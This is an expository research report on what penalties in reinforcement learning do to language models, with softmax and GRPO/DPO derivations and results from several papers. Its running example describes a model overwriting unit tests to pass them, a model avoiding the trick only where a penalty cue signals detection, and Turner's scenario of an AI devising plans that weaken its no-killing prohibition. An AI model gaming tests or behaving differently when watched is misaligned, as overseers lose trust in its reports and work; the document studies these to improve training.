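# Whether negative reward signals increase attention to the behaviour they penalise

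## What a penalty does in training, and what attention means here

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers of language models use it late in training to improve the models at tasks such as mathematics and programming and to remove unwanted behaviour. A penalty, or negative reward, is a training signal that lowers the score of an output relative to the alternatives. It may only make the behaviour rarer, or it may also make the behaviour more prominent to the model, and so more likely to come back. Psychologists have argued for about a century over a similar question about punishing animals and people.

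Suppose a model is learning to program, and a set of tests decides whether the code it writes for each problem works. The model can solve the problem, or it can add a few lines that replace the tests with ones that always pass. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a training environment with this loophole for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and one of the remedies it compares is a penalty for every answer in which a detector finds the trick. If the model stops replacing the tests after these penalties, it may have lost the habit, or it may still be as ready to use the trick as before, perhaps more so, but avoid it where it was penalised. Telling which has happened requires some knowledge of what a penalty changes.

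### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a penalty can make an answer extremely rare but cannot delete it.

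The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Reinforcement learning treats the whole model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the weights $\theta$, the network's adjustable numbers.

The reward is a single number for the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a second network on human comparisons between answers and use it to score new answers. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, every token of an answer receives the same reward,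 so if an answer overwrote its tests, the penalty would apply to its harmless variable names as well as to the offending lines.

### One update

The algorithm does not usually apply the raw reward $r$. It first subtracts a baseline $b$, typically the average reward of comparable answers, and the difference $r - b$ is the advantage. One update to the weights then has this form:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

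The last factor is the direction in which shifting the weights makes answer $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that keeps each step short (one millionth in Zhu and colleagues' experiments). Nathan Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the rule to an older algorithm, REINFORCE. Most methods now in use differ from REINFORCE mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of the step.

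In the coding example, the model writes an answer that replaces the tests, the detector flags it, and the grader gives it a low score. The algorithm subtracts the average from this score, which gives a negative number. It then works out which changes to the weights would make the answer more likely and makes small changes in the opposite direction.

So the computation behind a penalty is the same as the computation behind a reward, except for the sign. This does not by itself show that penalising a behaviour rehearses it, because a penalty moves the weights in the opposite direction from a reward, and only the changed weights remain after the update. If a penalty does leave a behaviour more prominent, that effect must be stored in those weights.

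### Only the comparison counts

Because the advantage sets the sign of the update, training can make an answer more likely even when its reward is negative. Suppose the coding model writes five answers to a hard problem. Four are honest failures and score −1. The fifth overwrites the tests, which earns it +1 for passing, but the developer deducts 1.5 for the overwriting, leaving −0.5. The average of the five is −0.9, so overwriting has an advantage of +0.4 and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.1. The update therefore makes overwriting more likely, though by less than it would have without the penalty. Conversely, an answer with a reward of +0.6 becomes less likely when the average is +0.9. If all five answers overwrite the tests and score −0.5, every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect.

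The same thing would happen without a baseline. Lambert points out that a baseline which depends only on the prompt makes updates less noisy without changing their average. The average stays the same because probabilities sum to one, so the answers cannot all become less likely together. If every possible answer received the same negative reward, the pushes against them would cancel out over many samples. Without a baseline, the answer that scored −0.5 would be pushed down whenever it came up, but the answers that scored −1 would be pushed down twice as hard, so over many samples probability would still move towards the −0.5 answer.

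Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, builds the comparison in directly. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*OR Else* (2026) defines the advantage as positive when a score is above the group mean and negative when it is below. Zhu and colleagues say that this rescaling keeps the sign of the raw reward. That is true of their scores of +1 and −1 whenever a group contains both, but not of graded scores such as those in the example.

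When a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages depend on which score is lower and how many answers have it, but not on the size of the gap. In the example the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +2 for overwriting and −0.5 for each failure. If the developer raises the deduction from 1.5 to 3, the overwriting answer scores −2, which is below the others, and its advantage becomes −2. If the deduction is raised to 30, the advantage is still −2. A rare offence also gets a larger negative advantage per answer than a common one. If four of the five answers had overwritten the tests and scored lowest, each would have had an advantage of only −0.5.

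GRPO also inherits a limit on each step from its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). With a typical setting, a batch stops pushing a penalised token down once the token has lost a fifth of the probability it had when the model wrote that batch. The limit resets with the next batch. GRPO also penalises only what the model itself still writes, which matters more for what remains afterwards. Once overwriting no longer appears in the samples, the penalties against it stop, however much of the tendency is left.

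Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) delivers a penalty without a grader in the loop. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), and train on the pairs directly:

$$\Delta\theta \propto c\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Here $g^+$ is the direction in which shifting the weights makes the preferred answer more likely, and $g^-$ is the corresponding direction for the rejected answer. The minus sign before $g^-$ is the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, explains that the weight $c$ is large when the model ranks the pair badly wrong, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model, and shrinks as the ranking improves. The model doesn't need to generate any answers during training, which *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists as a convenience. DPO can therefore also penalise text that the model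 would almost never have written itself, which GRPO rarely does.

### Three meanings of attention

The claim that a penalty increases attention to a behaviour could be about any of three quantities, and they can move in different directions.

*Recurrence* is how often the penalised behaviour appears in later outputs. To measure it in the coding model, one would give the model new problems and count the answers that overwrite the tests. The sample needs to be large, because even if none of 100 answers overwrites the tests, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent. At that rate, a product that answers millions of requests would overwrite tests often.

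*Availability* is how easily a new context or further training can bring the behaviour out again, however often it occurs now. To measure this, one might add a hint to the prompt that the tests are easy to edit, or train the model on a few examples of overwriting and count how many it takes before the behaviour returns. Overwriting may return quickly simply because it is easy, so the penalised model has to be compared with an otherwise identical one that never received the penalties.

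How often a model shows an ability in one setting can be a poor guide to how easily that ability can be brought out. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, and in one version they used only penalties for wrong answers. The model ended at 94.0 per cent correct on a standard test, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with thinking switched on. The network already had the ability, which switching thinking on could bring out, and the penalties brought it out with thinking off. An unwanted ability could in principle be as easy to bring out.

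A *penalty cue* is a feature of the situation that signals that a behaviour will be penalised there. If the detector ran only on problems whose prompt named the test function, the name could become such a cue. Sensitivity to the cue is measured as the difference between how often the model overwrites tests when the cue is present and how often it does so when the cue is absent. A model with a large difference would appear to have stopped overwriting tests when observed in its training environment, but would still overwrite them freely elsewhere.

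None of these is attention in the engineer's sense. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, contain attention layers, which compute how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. A penalty changes the weights in these layers, along with other weights in the model. But stronger attention to the word "test" after training would not show that overwriting had become more frequent or easier to bring out. A behaviour could also become easier to bring out without any visible change of that kind.

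### A penalty the model does not feel

A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever feels it a moment after the press, in the same surroundings, and can come to fear the lever, the sound that preceded the shock or the whole cage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the coding model finishes its answer, a grader computes a score separately, and the algorithm uses the score to change the model's weights. The next prompt does not include the score, and the model that processes it is slightly different from the one that was penalised.

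The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point about the word "reward" itself and replaces it with "cognition-updater". In its example, a person presses a button whenever an artificial agent puts trash in a trash can. The press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, whether or not the agent was thinking about the button. The same account implies that a penalty weakens whatever computations produced the answer, and there need not be any episode of being penalised for the model to dwell on.

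A model does read about a penalty if a developer writes the score into a later prompt or includes documents about the penalty in the training data. Otherwise, there is no obvious way for pain, fear or vigilance to explain the penalty's effect on a language model. Penalty cues are still possible, because the update depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Weight changes that make overwriting less likely after one kind of prompt may have little effect after another. The resulting behaviour can resemble an animal's caution near the lever without any of the feeling.

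Machine-learning researchers often use "negative reinforcement" to mean nearly the opposite of what psychologists mean by it. Psychologists call a consequence reinforcement if it makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and punishment if it makes the behaviour less frequent. "Positive" means only that the consequence adds something, and "negative" that it removes something. A rat that presses a lever more often because pressing switches off a shock is therefore an example of negative reinforcement. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "negative reinforcement" means lowering the probability of wrong answers, which a psychologist would call punishment.

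Psychologists also define punishment by its effect, so a shock that fails to reduce lever-pressing is not, strictly, a punishment. This report defines a penalty only by the training signal and treats its effect on behaviour as an open question. The deduction that left the overwriting answer at −0.5 among failures at −1 did not punish overwriting in the psychologists' sense, because the answer's total score still reinforced overwriting.

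## Three views of what a penalty leaves behind

Suppose penalising the coding model for overwriting its tests works, and it stops doing so on the training problems. There are three accounts of what has changed inside the model. The penalties may have removed the behaviour, so that the model now writes code it might already have written without them. They may have taught the model about overwriting tests, which it now avoids but could still do elsewhere. Or they may have suppressed the behaviour without removing or replacing it, as many psychologists have held about punishment.

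### A penalty subtracts

In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, penalising a token lowers its logit and raises the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its existing probability. When the coding model would otherwise begin to overwrite the tests, it might instead correct its function, print an intermediate value or write a few characters of nonsense. The penalty contains no information about which of these is best. The model's earlier training determines how much each one gains, so if correcting the function starts out far more likely than nonsense, it also gains far more.

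Unlike a penalty, a reward raises the probability of the answer the model wrote and lowers that of every alternative, including other correct answers. Zhu and colleagues think this is why their penalty-only models kept a wider range of solutions than models trained only on correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that penalties do little damage to what the model knows well. The model is nearly certain of many of the harmless tokens in a wrong answer, such as the brackets in a line of code. In their formula, the push on a token shrinks as its probability $p$ approaches 1, in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a token at 99 per cent gets about a twenty-fifth of the push of a token at 50 per cent. The updates also stop once the model stops making mistakes. However, the shrinking push would protect an entrenched bad habit just as well as good grammar, a drawback they do not dwell on.

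*AGPO* (2026) describes penalties as pruning, which works only if the model already has a strong enough prior to reach correct answers by elimination. A coding model that could not write the function honestly would have little honest code for a penalty to promote. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues, against Zhu and colleagues, that the probability freed by a penalty goes disproportionately to candidates that were already likely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for cases where a few options hold nearly all the probability. If one of those options is another way of cheating, the penalty makes that more likely too.

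### A penalty teaches

The opposite worry is that a penalty adds knowledge of the penalised behaviour to the model. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) imagines a powerful model that finds a bug in its developers' codebase and exploits it for a higher reward. The developers do not know how to fix the bug, so they give the exploit the lowest possible reward. The model might then memorise the bug so that it never uses it again. Roger calls this "negative knowledge" and is concerned that the model could later write the same bug into other code.

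The argument is strongest for very specific text. A model already gives any particular random password a tiny probability. To make one password even less likely without affecting thousands of similar strings, the network has to distinguish it from them, and the weights that do this contain information about the password. Anyone who can see the logits could extract it by looking for abnormally low scores.

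The password could also come out in ordinary use. Roger sketches a circuit that recalls the memorised text and then, depending on the context, makes it either unlikely or likely. Once the penalties have trained the model to recall the text, a new context only has to reverse the last step. Training can create such a context by accident. If some penalised text contains correct functions that appear nowhere else in the data, training the model to write correct functions encourages it to draw on penalised text. It may then also draw on penalised text that nobody wanted it to use. Roger's experiment, with passwords and a small model, produced a weak effect of this kind under rather special conditions.

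One reader of Roger's work asked about a broader version, in which the model learns that "these are the things to avoid saying" instead of simply learning not to say something, which might make the whole group easier to point to. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) gives this some indirect support. Models trained with negative examples became much better at telling correct answers from plausible but wrong ones, and the plausible wrong answers were the most useful for training. These models do know more about bad answers, but the result doesn't show whether they are also more ready to write them.

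Roger himself limits the claim. He does not count jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce material its training penalised) as evidence, because they usually bring out things the model could write before the penalties. Overwriting tests is not evidence either, because the model must already be able to do it before the detector can flag it. Penalties might still teach the model what the detector flags as cheating, or store in its weights a bug it had found once by luck. Negative knowledge is more plausible with DPO, because the text it penalises need not come from the model.

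### A penalty suppresses

B. F. Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), accepted that punishment reduces a behaviour at once, but doubted that the reduction lasts. He compared the tendency that survives punishment to Freud's repressed wishes. In *Verbal Behavior* he explained the reduction without supposing that the tendency weakens. On this account, punishment makes the behaviour, or the situation in which it usually occurs, unpleasant in itself. Whatever the animal does instead brings relief, which reinforces the alternative. A rat that freezes when it starts to reach for a lever it has been punished for pressing would learn to freeze, but would keep its full tendency to press the lever.

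William Estes, whose experiments on punished animals did much to establish the older view, later denied subtraction directly. He wrote that theories in which punishment reduces "associative strength", the learned bond between a situation and a response, "have not fared well".

Punishment also doesn't specify what the animal should do instead. Solomon (1964) describes a rat that learns to stay in a start box because running into the alley brings a shock. The experimenter has specified exactly what the rat must not do, but the rat can do anything that keeps it out of the alley. Dunham (1971) notes that all the explanations of suppression at the time assumed that some alternative response takes over. They differed on how the animal learns that response.

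Skinner's mechanism cannot apply unchanged to a language model, which feels no relief, but his conclusion might still hold. The weights that produce the overwriting could remain after the penalties, while changes elsewhere in the network suppress it on prompts like those in training. The phrase "without replacing" needs rewording, because a model's output probabilities sum to one, so making one output less likely always makes others more likely. For a language model, the phrase can only mean that the developer has not chosen what replaces the penalised behaviour.

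### Turner's argument about prohibitions

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), made a related argument in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022). It relies on "shard theory", which he developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that is formed by past reinforcement and activated in certain contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and a "friendship shard" begins to form.

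Turner's example of a value that grows is a baby's liking for juice:

1. The baby learns to drink juice when it is in front of her.
2. Later she is near some juice, turns, sees it and drinks. The reward now also strengthens turning towards juice.
3. Later still she is further away and bumbles about until she comes near it. That reward strengthens walking to where she knows the juice is.
4. Eventually these habits become part of a general ability to plan, which weighs juice against other things she values, such as friends.

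Each time the shard leads the baby to another reward, that reward extends the shard one step further back from the juice. Turner calls this self-chaining.

Suppose developers penalise an AI whenever it kills someone in training, and the AI acquires a strong shard, "If going to kill people, then don't", which many situations activate. Turner still thinks the result is fragile. When the AI is about to kill and refrains, it avoids a penalty it had predicted, and this may strengthen the shard a little. But refraining does not lead it to further occasions for refraining. The shard stays "stubby", in Turner's word, and plays no part in the AI's planning about what kind of agent to become.

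Meanwhile the AI's other shards keep developing. If it wants to make paperclips, the ban on killing sometimes gets in the way. A plan to delete the ban outright would probably fail, because the AI would foresee more killing and the no-killing shard would weigh against the plan. But the AI could arrive at a plan that weakens the ban without prominently involving killing, which would not activate the shard. Turner therefore recommends giving an AI a wish to protect and help people, which can chain in the way that juice does. He says the central step, that the prohibition stays primitive, is based on his current guesses and intuitions.

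The replies mostly tried to identify the real difference between juice and not killing. A reader called tailcalled proposed that it is how much the agent's choices affect its reward. A baby near some juice gets a reward if it walks over and none if it stays put, so it has something to learn. An agent that keeps well away from killing gets the same result whatever it does. But a baby who always carried a juice dispenser, or one lost in a desert, would also learn nothing more about finding juice. On this account, positive values can stop growing too, and prohibitions can grow wherever the agent could realistically break them. The proposal fits GRPO well, since equal scores within a group produce no update.

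Another reader compared drinking juice with avoiding mouldy food. Few situations involve drinking juice, so getting to one takes planning, whereas most situations already involve no mouldy food. If people were very easy to kill by accident, avoiding killing them would also take planning, and the prohibition on killing might become sophisticated. One reply was that the danger would then come from the world, not from the shard creating new occasions for itself. Its writer still expected the prohibition to become more sophisticated in such a world, and could not say exactly what difference remained. The first reader pointed out that avoiding mould can also take several steps, such as throwing food out, shopping and cooking, but that people soon master them and then have little left to learn.

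Someone else asked whether the AI could want not to kill. Not wanting to kill only rules out plans the agent has already made, but wanting to avoid killing could lead it to make new plans. The prohibition would have the same content but a different role. This suggestion does not explain how a penalty would make the agent want to avoid killing.

Another objection was that the zero point of a reward scale should not matter, because a choice between two actions depends only on the difference in their rewards. The objector then allowed that it matters when an agent can influence which choices it faces, since the agent has reason to seek a choice that includes a good action and avoid one where both actions are bad. The reply was that this reasoning describes an ideal agent. In an agent that is still learning, rewards strengthen circuits such as "approach juice" and penalties weaken them, so the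 order of events can affect what kind of agent it becomes. For a model that answers separate coding problems, the original objection is largely right, because subtracting the average reward removes the zero point and the model does not choose its prompts. The exception could matter for an agent on a long task, whose early actions determine which choices it faces later.

Turner's argument fits only partly under suppression. He supposes that the penalty builds something new, the "don't" shard, which is closer to teaching. Like Skinner, though, he expects the pressure towards the forbidden act to outlast the penalty.

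### Where the views part

All three views are consistent with overwriting becoming rarer on the training problems, so a fall in recurrence there cannot decide between them. Availability, measured by how many examples it takes to bring the trick back, is a better test. The penalised model should need more examples than an unpenalised copy if penalties subtract the trick, fewer if they teach it, and about as many if they only suppress it.

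They also disagree about what it means when the updates stop. Zhu and colleagues think this is good because it protects what the model has learned, while Turner thinks it is why a prohibition never develops fully. Skinner holds that the behaviour can return once punishment ends. A language model differs from a rat because its weights do not change after training ends, so overwriting could return only in a new context or through further training.

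In practice, the views disagree about discarding, or screening, in which the developer drops flagged answers from the update so that they are neither rewarded nor penalised. More than one view could be right, since penalties could remove a common trick and still teach the model a rare password.

| If a penalty... | Recurrence in training | Availability, compared with no penalty | New contexts | Penalising or discarding? |
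|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtracts | Falls and stays low | Lower | Low wherever the same weights produce the behaviour | Penalising, if the model has good alternatives |
| teaches | Falls | Higher, especially for text new to the model | Can exceed the rate without penalties | Discarding, especially for sensitive text |
| suppresses | Falls, then recovers if training continues without penalties | About the same | Returns where the penalty cue is absent | Little lasting difference; rewarding a replacement matters more |

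## Where the probability goes when one output is penalised

On the subtraction view, penalising a bad output moves probability to alternatives that were already likely. The softmax function mostly works this way, but unpenalised alternatives can also lose probability, and a penalised output can temporarily become more likely.

### How a penalty moves the logits

Take a model with a handful of possible outputs, which could be tokens at one position or whole answers. Output $j$ has logit $z_j$ and probability $\pi_j$. If $s$ is the output that earns the penalty, the softmax function gives

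$$\log \pi_s = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in $z_s$ raises $\log \pi_s$ by $1-\pi_s$ times as much. A small increase in any other logit $z_k$ lowers it by $\pi_k$ times as much. The penalty moves each logit in the opposite direction, so with an advantage of −1 and a step size $\eta$ the changes are

$$\Delta z_s = -\eta\,(1-\pi_s), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,\pi_k \quad (k \neq s)$$

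The penalised logit falls by almost $\eta$ if the output is rare, and hardly at all if it is nearly certain. Every other logit rises, with the largest rises going to the most likely outputs, and the total rise equals the fall in the penalised logit.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because only the differences between logits count. An output gains probability only if its logit changes by more than the average, with each output weighted by its own probability. For small steps this average is $\eta\,(\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_s)$, so an unpenalised output $k$ gains only if

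$$\pi_k > \sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_s$$

The calculation lets each logit move independently. A real network computes all its logits from shared weights, so a penalty also affects similar outputs and other prompts.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose the coding model has failed a test and can continue in four ways. It overwrites the tests 70 per cent of the time, corrects its function 20 per cent of the time, prints an intermediate value 9 per cent of the time and writes nonsense 1 per cent of the time. If the developer penalises the nonsense, with $\eta = 1$ to make the effect easy to see, the four logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99 respectively. The table compares this result with the effect of penalising the overwriting instead.

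| Output | Before | After penalising nonsense | After penalising overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Corrects the function | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| Prints a value | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Writes nonsense | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Penalising the nonsense makes overwriting more common and makes two unpenalised outputs, correcting the function and printing a value, rarer. Overwriting gains about ten percentage points, of which less than one comes from the nonsense and the rest from those two outputs. Their logits also rise, but the threshold for becoming more common is 0.53 in this case, and only overwriting is above it.

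Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) traces it to the softmax function's denominator, which grows when the penalty raises the logit of an already dominant output. Nearly every other output then loses probability, while the penalised one "is barely affected". That is true in percentage points, because the nonsense started at only 1%, but it lost almost four-fifths of that probability.

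Penalising the overwriting instead raises the probability of all three alternatives. This always happens when the penalised output is the most likely one, because $\sum_j \pi_j^2$ can never exceed the largest probability, so the threshold is zero or below. For the same reason, the most likely output never loses probability when the penalty falls on something else. Squeezing is also weak when the model spreads its probability over many similar options, but at most positions in a language model's answer, a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* found that the third-ranked token's probability was below 5 per cent in more than 95 per cent of cases.

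The example matters for a developer whose detector catches only unusual tricks. If the most common output is itself a trick that the detector misses, each penalty for a rare trick makes the common one more frequent. A different bad behaviour then replaces the penalised one, and a developer who counted all cheating together might conclude that the penalties had encouraged cheating.

### Why repetition matters

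Repeating the same penalty compounds the squeezing. After three penalties for nonsense, the model overwrites the tests 95 per cent of the time and corrects its function less than 4 per cent of the time. The push against nonsense does not weaken as its probability $\pi_s$ falls, because $1-\pi_s$ approaches 1.

In GRPO, penalties soon become rare because the model writes the nonsense only about once in 500 attempts after the first penalty. DPO can penalise a rejected answer again, however unlikely that answer has become.

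DPO reduces the weight on a pair as the model ranks it better, which should weaken the push against the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives very low probability, leaving the push against them large and noisy. Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why running DPO for too long on answers collected in advance makes even the preferred answers less likely, a case of likelihood displacement. A preferred answer is often not the model's most common output, so it can lose probability to that output, as correcting the function did, even though DPO also pushes the preferred answer up.

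In the derivation above, a penalised token gets a push of $1-\pi_s$, but in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues the push is $\pi_s(1-\pi_s)$, which is tiny for rare tokens. The extra factor $\pi_s$ accounts for how often the model writes the token, so it belongs in an average over many samples but not in the update from a single sample that contains the token. Their training objective divides by the probability the token had when the model wrote it, which cancels the factor at the start of each batch. At that point, a rare token in a wrong answer gets a push close to 1.

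### A penalised output that becomes more likely

Squeezing raises the probability of an output that was not penalised, but a penalised output can also become more likely. Suppose the coding model now gives three kinds of answer. It overwrites the tests (A) 90 per cent of the time, writes the expected results directly into the code (B) 9 per cent of the time, and solves the problem honestly (C) 1 per cent of the time. Both cheats receive a reward of −1 and the honest answer receives +1, so the average reward is −0.98.

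If training could average over every possible answer instead of a few samples, each logit would change by

$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of output $k$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use an update of this form for a sampled batch. The table gives the changes for a small step, in units of $\eta$. Its last column shows the natural gradient, an alternative rule that measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, where the ordinary gradient measures how far the logits move.

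| Answer | Probability | Reward | Change in logit | Change in probability | Change in probability, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overwrites the tests | 0.90 | −1 | −0.0180 | −0.0017 | −0.0180 |
| B: writes in the results | 0.09 | −1 | −0.0018 | +0.0013 | −0.0018 |
| C: solves it honestly | 0.01 | +1 | +0.0198 | +0.0004 | +0.0198 |

With the ordinary gradient, B becomes more likely even though every instance of it is penalised. The model produces B a tenth as often as A, so B's logit falls only a tenth as far, and B gains nearly four-fifths of the probability that A loses. The honest answer's logit changes the most, but that answer starts with so little probability that it gains less than B at first.

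B's rise is temporary. If the developer repeats the same update in many small steps, B climbs to about 20 per cent and starts to fall once A is down to about 58 per cent. By then the honest answer has reached about 22 per cent, and it keeps growing as both cheats become less likely.

Under the natural gradient, B's probability falls from the start. A and B have the same reward, so this rule lowers their logits by the same amount, and each loses the same fraction of its probability. The rewards are identical under both rules, so B's rise under the other rule comes from how the algorithm takes its steps and can happen without the penalty drawing attention to B. Developers use optimisers that follow neither rule exactly, so they have to measure whether a second cheat becomes more likely in a given run. If one appears early in training, that is weak evidence that the model learned it from the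 penalties.

### What GRPO does with the push

Suppose a model in GRPO training writes 16 answers to a problem, of which 15 score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so each good answer has an advantage of about +0.26 and the bad one about −3.87. The bad answer's advantage is as large in size as those of the 15 good answers combined. If all 16 get the same penalty, every advantage is zero and there is no update.

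GRPO therefore pushes hardest against rare outputs, which is where squeezing occurs, but the good answers in the group offset part of the squeezing. All 16 answers start from the same prompt, so they face the same choice of first token. The advantages add up to zero, so if all the answers count equally, the terms that raise other logits in proportion to $\pi_k$ cancel at the first token. A first token that none of the answers used keeps its logit, though it may still lose probability if the logit of the most popular first token rises. Once the bad answer has diverged from the good ones, nothing offsets its penalty, and squeezing can act at full strength on later tokens.

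The cancellation disappears when the algorithm does not subtract the group's average from the rewards. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed this case. When a batch has mostly failed, the update raises the logits of all outputs that the model did not sample, right or wrong. This helps if the unsampled probability is concentrated on right answers and hurts if it is concentrated on wrong ones. A second cheat that the model uses 1 per cent of the time is absent from 85 per cent of groups of 16 outputs, but from only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512. When it is absent, the update slightly raises its logit instead of penalising it.

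In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, Liu and colleagues found that training with small groups of samples made some correct tokens less likely, but no correct token lost probability when the groups were very large. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving with 16 answers per problem began to improve again when they continued its training with 512.

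Moderately larger groups can be worse for rare right answers, though. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so produces an update, but misses a particular rare correct approach. If half of a model's answers are right and the rare approach accounts for 1 per cent of all answers, their formula gives a 49 per cent chance with groups of two. The chance rises to 92 per cent with groups of eight, then falls to 72 per cent with 32 and 0.6 per cent with 512. Each such update can move probability from the rare approach to the right answers that appeared in the group, even as right answers become more common overall.

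### Training on wrong answers alone

These calculations cover single updates. Zhu and colleagues tested what happens over a whole run when every update is a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with the model writing eight answers to each problem. In one version they trained only on the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. In another they trained only on the correct answers, each with a reward of +1. In both versions they switched off the usual normalisation of rewards, which would have cancelled every update.

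They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts, and it falls when the model loses some of its ways of solving problems. The table gives both for the MATH test set and for AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
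|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training with penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH by more than 12 points, almost as much as GRPO did, so the probability taken from wrong answers must have gone largely to right ones. The model also kept its pass@256 score, while training on correct answers alone lowered that score by almost six points. The AIME figures show the same pattern but are less reliable, because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is a single problem.

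Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Entropy stayed close to its original level when they only penalised wrong answers, dropped quickly when they trained on correct answers, and ended up in between with GRPO. If squeezing had been the main effect, the penalty-only model should have lost much of its entropy too.

After training on penalties alone, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0 per cent of MATH problems in one attempt and 98.0 per cent within 64 attempts. Training with GRPO gave 93.9 and 98.2 per cent, so neither method was clearly better. Training on correct answers alone made the model's MATH scores significantly worse.

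The two one-sided methods have the same objective in theory, because the chances of a right answer and a wrong one add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. Averaged over all possible answers, their updates would be identical. The difference between the methods must therefore come from practical details, such as the small number of answers per problem, the limit on each step and the way the algorithm averages over answers of different lengths.

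The small number of answers probably matters a good deal. On a problem that the model always solves, training on correct answers keeps strengthening whichever solutions happen to come up, and the model can drift towards a few of them. Training on wrong answers has no effect there, because there are none to penalise. On a problem that the model always fails, training on correct answers does nothing, while training on wrong answers keeps lowering the probability of whatever the model tries. Penalties alone should therefore work best for a model that already succeeds fairly often, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on MATH.

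Zhu and colleagues report two limitations. They mainly tested Qwen models, which were already strong at reasoning, and performance declined noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates. Performance did not decline when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the normal weight. That version scored 76.6 on MATH with one attempt per problem and 96.7 with 256 attempts, close to the best result on both measures.

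### When penalties spread probability and when they concentrate it

*Beyond the Sampled Token* tested its objection to Zhu and colleagues' account by tracking the probability of each of the three most likely tokens at every position while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small Llama model. Under GRPO, probability moved steadily towards the top token. Training on wrong answers alone slowed this movement but did not stop it, which the paper attributes to squeezing.

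Squeezing may not be the explanation, because a model that learns to solve problems should also become more certain of its next step. The paper's test results also suggest that concentrating probability somewhat did little harm in this case. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen model solved 25.8 per cent of problems in one attempt and 76.4 per cent in 256 attempts before training. After training only on wrong answers, it solved 39.5 and 80.3 per cent, and after training with GRPO it solved 41.7 and 76.1 per cent.

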